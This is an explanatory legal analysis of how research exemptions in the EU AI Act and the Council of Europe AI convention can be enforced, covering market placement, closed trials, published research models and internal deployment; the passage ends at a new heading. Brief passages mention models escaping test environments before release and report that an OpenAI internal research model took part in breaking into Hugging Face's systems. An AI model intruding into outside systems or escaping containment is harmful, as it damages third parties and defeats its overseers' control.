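# Enforcing research-and-development exemptions in AI regulation

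## What do research exemptions in AI law cover, and why are they hard to check?

A research exemption is a clause that wholly or partly excludes artificial intelligence (AI) research, development or testing from a law or treaty. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has several. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), has one. A developer whose work falls under such a clause is exempt from most of the other duties in the law or treaty, and usually files nothing to say it is relying on the exemption. Enforcers therefore have to find out from outside whether a system that its developer treats as unreleased research really is that.

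### Models, systems and the path to release

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train a model by running it on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Training a large model can take months on thousands of specialised chips, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Anyone who has a checkpoint and enough hardware can run that version of the model. Running a model to obtain outputs is different from training it, but the same chips can do both.

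A system is what people use, a model combined with other components. Wernick and Meding (2025) write in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a legal analysis from the University of Tübingen for machine-learning researchers, that a user interface is enough to turn a model into a system under the AI Act. On their reading, even a demonstration on a website can be enough. One model may be part of many systems. Under the Act, a model that can perform a wide range of tasks is a general-purpose AI model.

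Developers usually begin with small experiments, then do a long training run, then train the model further to shape its behaviour. They test the resulting checkpoints and often let their own staff work with a promising one. A few outside testers may get access next. Finally, the developer releases the model, either as an online service while keeping the weights, or as weights that anyone can download. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's convention (Council of Europe, 2024) divides this process into eight stages, from planning and design through testing, "supply/making the systems available for use" and deployment to retirement. It adds that the stages often repeat and need not happen in order. That is a fair description of current practice, and it makes any rule that depends on a single moment of release hard to apply, because a developer can sell access to one checkpoint while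 it continues training a near-copy.

### The wording of the exemptions

Article 3(3) of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities are carried out in a way that has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". A developer can lose the exemption by making the system available or, well before that, by testing it in a way that could affect people's rights. The convention does not define "made available for use".

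Two other provisions still apply during research. Article 13 calls on states to enable supervised environments for experiments, and Article 25(2) has them exchange information about risks, including risks that arose in research. Both are addressed to governments, and neither requires developers to report anything.

Paragraphs 33 to 35 of the explanatory report describe what the drafters intended. Exempt research should still respect human rights law, domestic law and the recognised ethical standards of science. Paragraph 34 matters more for enforcement. Under it, systems that reach users as a result of exempt research would in principle have to comply with the convention "including in regard to their design and development", so the obligations would extend to work done while the research was exempt. The report's preface states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty,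 but Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as an important aid to reading the obligations. There is little other evidence of the drafters' intentions, because the drafting group met in confidence and the public papers from the plenary sessions do not reveal what individual states wanted.

The convention binds states and regulates companies only indirectly. A state must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For everyone else, the state must "address" the risks but may choose how. The exemption therefore limits what governments owe one another under the treaty. Governments can still regulate research at home, and Article 22 explicitly allows them to grant wider protection.

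The convention is also not yet in force, because five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026 and a single ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are needed, three of them from members. The treaty takes effect only after a three-month wait, so even four ratifications in December 2026 would bring it into force no earlier than April 2027. On ratifying, the EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors through the AI Act, so the Act's wording is mostly what matters for companies in the EU.

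The AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and puts its most extensive duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems and of general-purpose AI models. A provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops the system or model. High-risk systems include those for recruitment, policing and medical devices. Placing a system or model on the market, or putting a system into service, triggers the providers' duties. Placing on the market means first supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either to a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) or for the provider's own use.

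Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they are specifically built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before the system or model goes on the market or into service. Such work must still comply with other EU law, and Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, outside the laboratory.

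The definition of general-purpose AI models in Article 3(63) contains a further exemption. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Series* (2024), it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. While a model meets that description, it is not legally a "general-purpose AI model", so the duties for such models do not apply.

Recital 25, reproduced in full on the AI Act Explorer website, gives the reasoning behind these articles. Recitals explain an EU law but create no duties of their own. This one distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented research, testing and development activity". Both are outside the Act until the system is released. Once in service, a system stays exempt only if its sole purpose is scientific research. Any other AI system that researchers use in their work, such as a commercial chatbot, remains subject to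 the Act.

Research exemptions fall into two kinds. A stage exemption lasts until a system is released or put to use. A purpose exemption depends on what the system is built and used for, and can last as long as the system does.

| Provision | What it leaves out | What ends the exemption | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, Article 3(3) | Research and development on systems not yet made available for use | Making the system available, or testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Stage |
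| AI Act, Article 2(6) | Systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | Any other purpose and, on Wernick and Meding's reading, placing on the market | Purpose |
| AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before release | Placing on the market or putting into service; real-world testing is never covered | Stage |
| AI Act, Article 3(63) | Models in use for research, development or prototyping | Placing on the market | Stage, with a condition on use |

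To check a stage exemption, an inspector has to find out whether and when anyone outside the developer received the system, and the answer can change from one day to the next. A purpose exemption is harder to check from records, because the inspector has to establish what the developer intended when it built the system and what every user has done with it since.

The amendment to the AI Act that negotiators agreed in May 2026 changes other parts of Articles 2 and 3 but leaves the research exemptions as they were (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) reported that companies and researchers had asked for clarification of the exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. The European Commission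 promised to make this a priority in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) describes, and guidelines on transparency in July, but does not appear to have published any on the research exemptions by early December.

### Why legislators exempt research

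The first reasons given in Recital 25 are freedom of science and support for innovation. If researchers had to document and assess every experimental model as though it were a product, most of that effort would go into models that nobody will ever use. A regulator with power over which experiments a laboratory may run would also have some power over what it can discover.

Wernick and Meding argue that academic researchers lack the time, budget and expertise to comply with the Act, whereas a large company can hire a compliance department. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risk from before development until the end of the system's life, keep records of design choices and data, take measures for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and document all of this. For general-purpose models, a draft of the accompanying code of practice contained roughly 50 pages of requirements. Fines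 reach €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules and €35 million for prohibited practices. The people who wrote the first version of the Act seem to have given little thought to the burden on researchers. The Commission did not review the effect on academic research, and critics complained that early drafts contained no research exemptions, which legislators added during the legislative process.

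The remaining argument for the exemption is that research exposes few people to harm. A system that never leaves the laboratory cannot reject anyone's loan application or misidentify anyone to the police. Nazarian's *AI systems in research and development*, a law-firm commentary, describes the pre-release exemption as resting on market-based logic. That fits a law modelled on product safety rules, which normally apply once a product reaches the market. The convention's drafters relied on the same idea more cautiously, excluding any testing that could interfere with people's rights. Research must therefore keep exposure low to qualify for the treaty's exemption, whereas Article 2(8) largely assumes low exposure, except in real-world testing.

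The strength of the exposure argument depends on what happens before release. It is strong for a prototype that three engineers try out on stored data, but weaker for a capable model that a company's whole staff uses every day. People disagree about whether such internal deployment counts as release. The argument offers little reassurance about a model that could do damage by escaping its test environment or through the theft of its weights, because both can happen before release.

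### Complaints from both sides

Much of the published criticism comes from people who find the exemptions too narrow or too confusing. Bizzaro and Napolitano, in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, warn that the framework is becoming so complex and ambiguous that it may stifle the research it is meant to protect. Wernick and Meding note that major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, but argue that uploading a model to a public repository may count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. They read Article 2(6) as covering only putting a system into service, for in-house science or for direct use by a research partner. A scientist could therefore lose the exemption by publishing a model, as the field encourages. This would depend largely on the meaning of "commercial activity", which Wernick and Meding themselves call ambiguous.

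Others worry that the exemptions are too easy to claim. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2025), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, argue that the clauses rest on distinctions that may not fit contemporary research, such as the one between research and commerce. Units at Google or Meta, for example, publish papers much as a university department does, while their employer sells products based on related work. Wernick and Meding report that some commentators would let a unit such as Google Health use the scientific exemption in certain circumstances. They also accept that too generous a reading would weaken companies' obligations.

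Industry is already pressing for generous readings. Pinsent Masons describes a paper in which the European pharmaceutical federation EFPIA argued that AI systems "used solely for the purpose of medicines R&D" are exempt, citing Articles 2(6) and 2(8) and Recital 25. That phrase is close to the Act's wording, but Article 2(6) requires that a system be *specifically developed* for science as well as put into service for it. A general tool that a drug company bought and used only in its research department would meet EFPIA's description and could still fail the statutory test. It is also doubtful whether drug development, which aims at a product, is purely "scientific" in the recital's sense. EFPIA may well be right about many systems, but its reading would make the exemption depend on how the user currently uses the system. Current use is easier to assert than a system's development history,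 and easier to change after an inspection.

### The enforcement problem

Suppose a regulator hears that a company trained a large model in the spring and has announced nothing since. The regulator writes to ask about the model, and the company replies that it is research.

A regulator would normally check a claim to the exemption against the developer's documents, but the documents that could show what a system is, what it is for and who has it are largely those that the law requires only of non-exempt developers. Under the AI Act, these are the risk management file, the technical documentation and the operating logs. The convention's equivalents are the duties on states to ensure that information about systems with significant effects on human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies (Article 14), and that risks and impacts are documented (Article 16). A valid claim to the exemption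 removes these duties, and so does an invalid one for as long as nobody challenges it. An authority that wants to test a claim must therefore begin without these records or find a power to demand them that survives the exemption. The problem will grow when the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems take effect, which the 2026 amendment postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the exemption has fewer high-risk duties to remove.

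Developers still have one reason to keep good records. Compliance is due at release and, under paragraph 34 of the explanatory report, extends to design and development, so a company that means to sell its system has to prepare early and will have records to show a regulator. Wernick and Meding make the same point about the AI Act, under which planning for compliance has to start in the research phase. This is less help to a regulator in the cases that matter more, where a developer plans to keep its model in-house indefinitely or hand it quietly to a partner. Such a developer has no launch to prepare for and may have no records.

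Developers also decide for themselves whether they are exempt. Neither Article 3(3) of the convention nor Article 2(8) of the Act requires them to apply, notify anyone or get approval to use the exemption, so a company can rely on its own lawyers' reading of the clause. Because the boundaries are unsettled, many of the resulting mistakes will be honest ones. An authority that works from public evidence will mostly catch people like a doctoral student who uploads a model to a public website, wrongly believing it is exempt. If a company makes the same mistake about a model on its own servers, outsiders can't see any evidence of it.

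Even a cooperative developer with full records cannot prove that it has not released a system. The claim covers every route by which the system could have reached someone, including a public download, a paid online service, a demonstration page, a copy on a partner's servers, or a subsidiary's product with the model built into it. One customer's invoice is enough to refute the claim, but no number of clean searches can prove it, because the system could have been released somewhere nobody checked. A stock check can show that a physical product has left the factory, but it doesn't work for a model, because copying the weights leaves the original in place and unchanged.

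It may also be unclear which model the claim refers to. A training project produces many checkpoints, and the developer may release one, keep another, and train a third further until its weights match neither. If the company says that "the model" is unreleased, an inspector has to know which file it means and how much a released version must differ before it counts as a separate system. Purpose exemptions are also hard to check, because a "sole purpose" claim means that the system has no other purpose, and a single commercial use defeats it.

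Legal systems often deal with negative claims, usually by deciding who has to prove what and how much proof is enough. A tax office can accept a company's claim that it has no hidden income without being certain, as long as it has accounts, a right to inspect them and a penalty for false ones. The research exemptions lack similar arrangements. Neither Article 2(8) nor Article 3(3) specifies who bears the burden of proof, what evidence would meet it, or how often a developer would have to show that its claim is still true.

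## When has an AI system been made available to others?

A stage exemption lasts until the developer supplies the system to someone else, so an authority enforcing it needs a test for supply. EU law has a detailed test, which the AI Act shares with the rules on toys, lifts and machinery. The convention has only the phrase "made available for use".

### The test in EU law

Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10) of the AI Act, a release counts as placing an AI system on the market if the system is supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The exemption ends on the date of the first such release.

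Two European Commission documents interpret these terms. The *Blue Guide*, last revised in 2022, explains them for EU product law in general and was written with physical goods in mind. The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply them to general-purpose models. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But only the Commission enforces the duties of general-purpose model providers, and it has said it will follow its guidelines when doing so. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, its enforcement powers have included fines since 2 August 2026.

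Under the *Blue Guide*, supply can begin before delivery because it includes any offer that could lead to a customer receiving a finished product, such as an advertising campaign. Supply requires an offer or agreement between at least two parties to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product, and a loan, lease or gift is enough. Nothing physical has to change hands, so the test can cover a model that customers use over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers. On this reading, a stolen model is still not on the market, however many people run it, because the thief received no offer and made no agreement.

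The Commission's guidelines give nine examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market, each of which counts when it happens in the EU for the first time. In four, the recipient gets a copy of the model: in a software library, by download from a public repository, in physical form, or on the customer's own infrastructure. In another four, people use the model, often without receiving a copy, through an application programming interface (API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model), a cloud computing service, a chatbot on a website, or a mobile app. The ninth is a developer's own use of a model in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. The Commission adds that each case still needs its own assessment.

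The line between supplying software and performing a service is not always clear. The same question arises under the EU's new product liability rules. In *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, the European Law Institute tentatively proposes asking whether the provider makes the software available to end users as a tool or uses it to perform a service. Under that test, a consultancy that ran its own unreleased model and sold clients the resulting reports would be performing a service, not supplying the model, though the Commission's ninth example might still apply to it.

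In ordinary product law, "first" refers to each individual item. A manufacturer places each toaster on the market separately, so one sold after the rules change has to meet the new rules even if thousands of identical ones were sold earlier. A model has no individual items, because every download is an exact copy. The Commission's guidelines apply "first" to the model as a whole, so the relevant date is when the developer first made it available. On that approach, a developer that withdraws a model after a week has still placed it on the market and can't become exempt again.

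For online sales, the *Blue Guide* requires an offer that targets users in the EU, so a website that is only accessible there is not enough. The Commission looks at where the seller delivers, which languages it uses and how customers can pay. These criteria fit physical goods better than AI models. A hosted model needs no delivery, and many websites are in English, which is an official EU language, so the best evidence of targeting is probably whether the developer accepts sign-ups and payments from the EU.

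If a developer gives its model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, then under the Commission's guidelines the model is on the EU market too. The developer is the model's provider unless it had excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the other company becomes the provider. Because the other company's sale brought the model to the EU market, the evidence may be in that company's files.

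"Commercial activity" is the least settled condition. The *Blue Guide* describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and says authorities should judge each case by how regularly the supplier provides them, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can meet this description, but occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally do not. Payment isn't necessary, though it helps to show a business context. Other evidence might include charging businesses for a model that academics can use for free, or showing advertisements on the site that hosts it, both of which the Commission lists as "monetisation" in the separate rules on open-source models.

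Developers have some room to dispute the Commission's interpretations. The law firm Noerr accuses the Commission of using the *Blue Guide* to stretch legal definitions beyond their wording, and gives online trade as an example. Noerr says the Commission is thereby claiming legislative powers it does not have. A developer facing a fine could make the same argument against the 2025 guidelines.

### The convention's undefined phrase

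Article 3(3) of the convention does not specify to whom, where or in what context a developer must make a system available for the exemption to end. If a hobbyist puts a homemade system online for anyone to use, the convention's exemption presumably ends. Under the Act, the hobbyist normally would not have placed the system on the market, because that requires commercial activity.

Paragraph 15 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report gives the best clue to what the drafters meant. It lists examples of activities in a system's life, and the fourth to seventh are testing, "supply/making the systems available for use", deployment, and operation and monitoring. The slash suggests that making a system available means supplying it, which normally involves a recipient. Because deployment and operation are listed separately, the exemption would end when the system is handed over, even if the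 recipient never used it. Testing is also listed separately from supply, so giving an outsider access only to run tests would not obviously end the exemption.

The list is weak support for that inference. The drafters based it on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, offered it only as examples, and wrote that the activities can depend on the technology and change over time. A state could also argue that "available for use" means ready for others to use, which would include a finished system that has been offered but that nobody has yet accepted. Article 1(2) gives states some flexibility in how they carry out the treaty, so the exemption may end at different moments in different countries.

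### Seven kinds of access

The table gives the most likely answers for seven kinds of access within the EU. There is no case law yet, so these answers are interpretations of the texts.

| Who gets access | Placing on the market under the AI Act? | "Made available for use" under the convention? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading weights from a company | Yes | Yes, if weights alone count as a system |
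| Paying customers, through an interface | Yes | Yes |
| The public, in a company's free preview | Yes | Yes |
| A few selected customers, in a closed trial | Probably, once they use it for real work | Probably, on the same condition |
| A government tester | Probably not | Probably not |
| Evaluators under contract to the developer | Probably not | Probably not |
| Anyone, by downloading weights that a university published with a paper | Disputed | Probably |

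A public download is the easiest case to prove, because the upload is dated and publicly visible. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is the organisation that uploads the model, not the repository's owner. An open-source licence can reduce the provider's duties, but the model has still been released. The convention is less clear, because it covers AI systems, and a file of weights without the software to run it may be only part of a system.

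When a developer sells access to a model through an interface, the remaining question is usually when the model became available. For goods that EU customers order online directly from abroad, the *Blue Guide* lets authorities begin checks as soon as the offer targets EU users, but it treats each product as placed on the market only once a customer's order has gone through. If the same rule applies to a model hosted in the United States, a developer could advertise it in Europe for weeks while the exemption still applied. The guidelines refer only to when the developer first makes the model available through the interface, and do not specify whether that means the announcement, the first account or the first request.

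Companies often call an early public version a "beta" or a "research preview", but neither label appears in the legal test. A company that opens a free chatbot to the public is supplying it for use, and usually hopes to attract customers. The closest exception in the *Blue Guide* is for prototypes shown at trade fairs and demonstrations. It requires complete control and supervision, such as expert operators and limits on public contact, as well as a visible sign that the product is not yet for sale. Whether a release qualifies depends on who can use the system and whether the developer supervises them. An engineer who demonstrates a model on stage could therefore meet the conditions, but a website where anyone can enter any prompt could not.

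Closed trials are harder to classify. One recipient is enough to meet the definition, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market once its developer makes it available to a single company in the EU that will build on it. The developer would cite another exception in the *Blue Guide*, for pre-production units that a manufacturer hands over for testing while they are still in the stage of manufacture. A car maker can show that a prototype is unfinished, but an AI developer can nearly always claim that its model is, because it may keep training it after launch much as it did before.

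How the customers use the model is better evidence. They may be running prepared test cases and reporting faults, or relying on its answers in their business. An inspector would also want to know whether the contract forbids productive use, whether anyone pays and whether access ends with the trial. If a bank uses its trial account to sort real loan applications, the developer has supplied the model for use, even if the contract describes the arrangement as a trial. A trial that affects the bank's customers may also count as real-world testing, which Article 2(8) does not exempt. Neither Commission document covers closed trials of AI models, so a developer could defend a borderline case in good faith.

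When a government institute tests an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, the developer has given an outsider access. This arguably does not count as release, because the *Blue Guide* ties "use" to the manufacturer's intended purpose for a product, and few developers build a model in order to have it tested. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model, because its developer may describe its purpose broadly enough to cover almost anything. There is still a good practical reason to accept the argument. If testing counted as release, developers would have a reason to keep government testers out until launch, when the results are least useful. The answer would change if the officials began to use the model in their own work, for example if a cybersecurity agency tested how well a model finds software flaws and then kept the account to look for flaws in government networks.

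Evaluators under contract are in a similar position, except that the developer pays them to work for it. The Commission's guidelines treat development work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own, and it would be odd to treat testing differently. The same reasoning would apply to hundreds of freelancers who rate a model's answers, since neither the *Blue Guide* nor the guidelines limit how many people can be involved. An inspector should ask who sets the tasks, who controls the weights, and whether the evaluators may keep their access or use the outputs for themselves. The arrangement is harder to classify if an evaluator accepts free access instead of a fee, but it looks like supply, because the access is worth something only if the evaluator can use the model for its own purposes.

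### Models published with academic papers

Wernick and Meding argue in a position paper that ordinary academic publication can make the AI Act apply, because neither Article 2(6) nor Article 2(8) exempts uploading a model. They also doubt that publication is part of research, since a dictionary defines research as systematic investigation and a scientist can investigate without uploading anything. This second argument is weak, because other scientists often can't check a result without the model that produced it.

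Most of the dispute is about "commercial activity". Wernick and Meding would extend the term to professional activity in general. They reason that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so it should apply more widely than ordinary product law. Its definition of a provider includes public authorities, and many high-risk systems are meant for public bodies, so excluding non-commercial actors would defeat the law's purpose. They add that the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity only for deployers.

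The argument about public authorities leaves out putting into service, which has no commercial condition. A police force that builds a high-risk system for itself comes under the Act even if "commercial" has its everyday meaning. The exemption for deployers may also support the everyday meaning. Legislators wrote "non-professional" there and "commercial" in Article 3(10), which suggests that they meant different things. If every professional supply were commercial, the word "commercial" would add very little.

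The factors in the *Blue Guide* also favour most academics. A doctoral student who uploads one model so that others can check a result supplies it once and has no commercial aim. A university group that releases a new model every few months with an industrial partner looks more commercial, and a company's research laboratory looks even more so.

As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines treat a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), which is typical for a model with about a billion weights. According to a footnote, the Commission raised this threshold from a lower figure because academic groups and research non-profits had trained some of the models below 10²³ in its reference list purely for research, and it considered these "unrepresentative of models that should be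 in scope". The footnote does not create an exemption, and a well-funded university consortium could exceed the threshold.

Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) reports that publicly funded projects have to publish their models openly, so that anyone can download the weights and use them, including commercially. The developers therefore know from the start that businesses may use their model, which makes the release harder to describe as non-commercial. However, the *Blue Guide* refers to the supplier's intentions and does not mention the recipients' plans.

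*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide for programmers, places many researchers who develop general-purpose models for science entirely outside the Act, along with any development outside commercial activity. Wernick and Meding would agree that the definition has a commercial condition, but they think it excludes fewer researchers from the Act.

Even if Wernick and Meding are right, the number of researchers with new duties may be modest. The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and most published models are neither. They suggest that a researcher in a high-risk field could publish only the weights, without an interface or demonstration page, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. They also suggest stating that a release is for research only. For a general-purpose model, this could leave the researcher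 with more duties, because the Commission does not accept a research-only licence as open source. If the release still counted as placing on the market, the researcher would have the full set of duties instead of the reduced set for open-source models.

Wernick and Meding are right that no clause protects publication as such, and their argument is strong for corporate laboratories. But a single upload by a university researcher probably involves no commercial activity, and so is not a placing on the market. Wernick and Meding accept that enforcers are unlikely to prioritise research organisations, and worry more that cautious university lawyers will advise against publishing. The convention has no commercial condition, so the same upload probably ends the exemption there, although the convention itself imposes no duties on the researcher.

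### Later versions of a released model

Developers keep training their models after release, so a company may sell one version while its engineers work on a stronger one. Whether the stronger version is still exempt depends on whether it is legally a new model.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main training stage that gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, counts as development of the same model. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), takes this to mean that further development by the original provider never creates a new model.

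Suppose a company finishes a pre-training run in March and gives one EU customer paid access to an early version in May. By September it has used the same run to train a far more capable version that only its own engineers have seen. Under the Commission's approach, the company placed the model on the market in May, which ended the exemption. The September version counts as the same model, so it isn't exempt either. If the company had started a new pre-training run in June, the resulting model would be separate and still exempt.

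The company could object that the Commission wrote those paragraphs to explain the duties of general-purpose model providers, and did not present them as an interpretation of Article 2(8). That article exempts research and testing before release, and nobody has released the September version. The *Blue Guide* gives this objection some support. Under it, a modified product, including one modified by a software update, counts as new if three conditions are met: (1) the change affects its performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, (2) the hazard is different or the risk greater, and (3) someone makes the modified product available. A substantially changed version would therefore have its own release date, and work on it could be exempt until that date.

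The *Blue Guide* is more relevant to AI systems, such as a recruitment tool, than the 2025 guidelines, which cover only models. The European Commission has announced separate guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the point. In paragraph 15 of the convention's explanatory report, the Council of Europe also accepts that the activities in a system's life may begin again after substantial changes to the system or its intended use, but it does not define "substantial".

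The Commission's guidelines apply a different rule when an outsider changes the model. The outsider normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. An outside company that used 3 × 10²⁴ operations for further training would have a new model, with its own research phase and release date. If the original developer did the same training, it would still have the old model. It can be unclear who counts as an outsider, for example when a customer adapts a model through the developer's interface. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

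If the Commission's approach holds, an inspector only has to show that the developer released something from the same pre-training run, not a particular file. That may be much easier if an older version is on public sale. The developer then has a reason to say that its new model came from a separate run. This is hard to check when the developer has used common techniques such as distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, or merging, which combines the weights of two or more models. The Commission mentions both as reasons it is difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins, but it does not explain how to date a model merged from a released run and an unreleased one.

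## Does use by the developer's own staff count as making a system available?

Developers often deploy a model internally, for use by their own staff, weeks or months before releasing it, and they never release some models. If an exemption for the research-and-development stage lasts until an outsider gets access, a company can run its best model throughout its business and still be exempt. Ending the exemption when staff start using the model makes the company's duties start earlier, and an inspector no longer has to find an outside recipient.

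The AI Act does not mention internal deployment, but California's Senate Bill 53 does. The most detailed analysis is Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a chapter of a legal commentary. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an earlier version as a memorandum and summarised it in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). Both versions call the question open but conclude that use inside the company generally brings a system under the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

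### How far internal models run ahead

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Pistillo quotes this figure and gives individual examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in 2023. Late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of the model for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and more staff adopted it over time.

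If only outside release ended the exemption, a company's best model might typically spend about two months in daily in-house use before the Act's duties began. This estimate assumes METR's figure mostly reflects the delay between in-house use and release, which an average can't show.

Developers use some models internally with no plan to release them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many "exploratory versions" it trains as part of its "standard R&D process". The company was not making a legal argument, but a regulator would have to decide which counted: that the model was an exploratory research version, by the company's description, or that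 it was an everyday tool for its staff.

Model 2 was moderately better than Mythos 5, Anthropic's other leading model at the time. Bianews' *Anthropic单季收入破百亿，比Mythos 5还强的模型又曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results from CoBench, an internal test of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development. The model has to find the cause of each problem using only the code and documents that existed when it occurred. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, while Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would need at least 85%. On the company's broader capability index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead, with a wide margin of error. Small differences on CoBench don't mean much, since an older model, Mythos Preview, beat Mythos 5 with 54.8%.

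Outsiders can learn about such models only what the developer lets them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

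An internal model can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident, but companies may not have to report future ones.

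### Systems that a developer uses itself

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU. Under Article 3(11), a provider can do this by supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". This is the best argument that the Act covers use by the developer's own staff, because it relies on the words of an article rather than on analogy. Pistillo adds that the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company, and that a provider can be based anywhere in the world. The own-use clause also has an obvious purpose, since without it a bank that built a system for scoring loan applicants and supplied it to no one else would not take on a provider's duties.

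A developer's best reply is that an in-house tool may have no "intended purpose". Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and an in-house tool may have none of these. Pistillo answers that if the provider meant to deploy the system internally, internal use is its purpose. The developer could still say that it built the model to sell and that its staff are only trying it out.

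The *Blue Guide* dates putting into service from the end user's first use of the product for its intended purpose. An engineer who uses a coding model to repair the company's live software is using it for that purpose, even if the company also hopes to sell it later, but an engineer who runs it on prepared test problems is not. The date may be hard to fix when staff use and evaluate a model over the same period, as Anthropic's staff did with the Opus 4.6 snapshots. One workable date would be the day when most employees could use the model for their ordinary work, although the Act does not require such widespread use.

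If use by the developer's own staff counts as making a system available, it ends the pre-release exemption in Article 2(8). Pistillo therefore sees no conflict between that exemption and coverage of internal deployment. The exemption applies while the developer builds the system, and the Act applies once people inside the company start using it. A system built and used only for science might stay exempt after that, under the separate "sole purpose" test in Article 2(6).

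The Act could also cover internal use through its rules for deployers. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the EU, wherever the system was developed, and Article 3(4) defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their own authority. Pistillo suggests that an American developer's technical staff in Europe could qualify as deployers when they use the company's internal coding agent. It makes more sense to treat their employer as the deployer, because employees normally use such tools under the company's authority, not their own.

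Even then, the deployer argument may add little. In guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices, which Pistillo quotes, the Commission defines "use" as use after a system has gone on the market or into service. Under that definition, a company can't be a deployer of its own system until it has put the system into service, and whether it has done so is the point in dispute. The Act also puts most of its duties on providers. The deployer argument is more useful when one company in a group develops a system and another uses it.

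The broadest argument rests on Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. Recital 12 lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company runs an internal system abroad to automate its AI research and sends the results to its staff in Europe, who use them. The article's wording fits this case. But Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and own use counts as putting into service only if it happens in the EU. A company that runs the system only in California may therefore be a deployer without being a provider. It would also be very hard to trace which ideas or lines of code reaching a European office came from a particular model.

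### Models inside those systems

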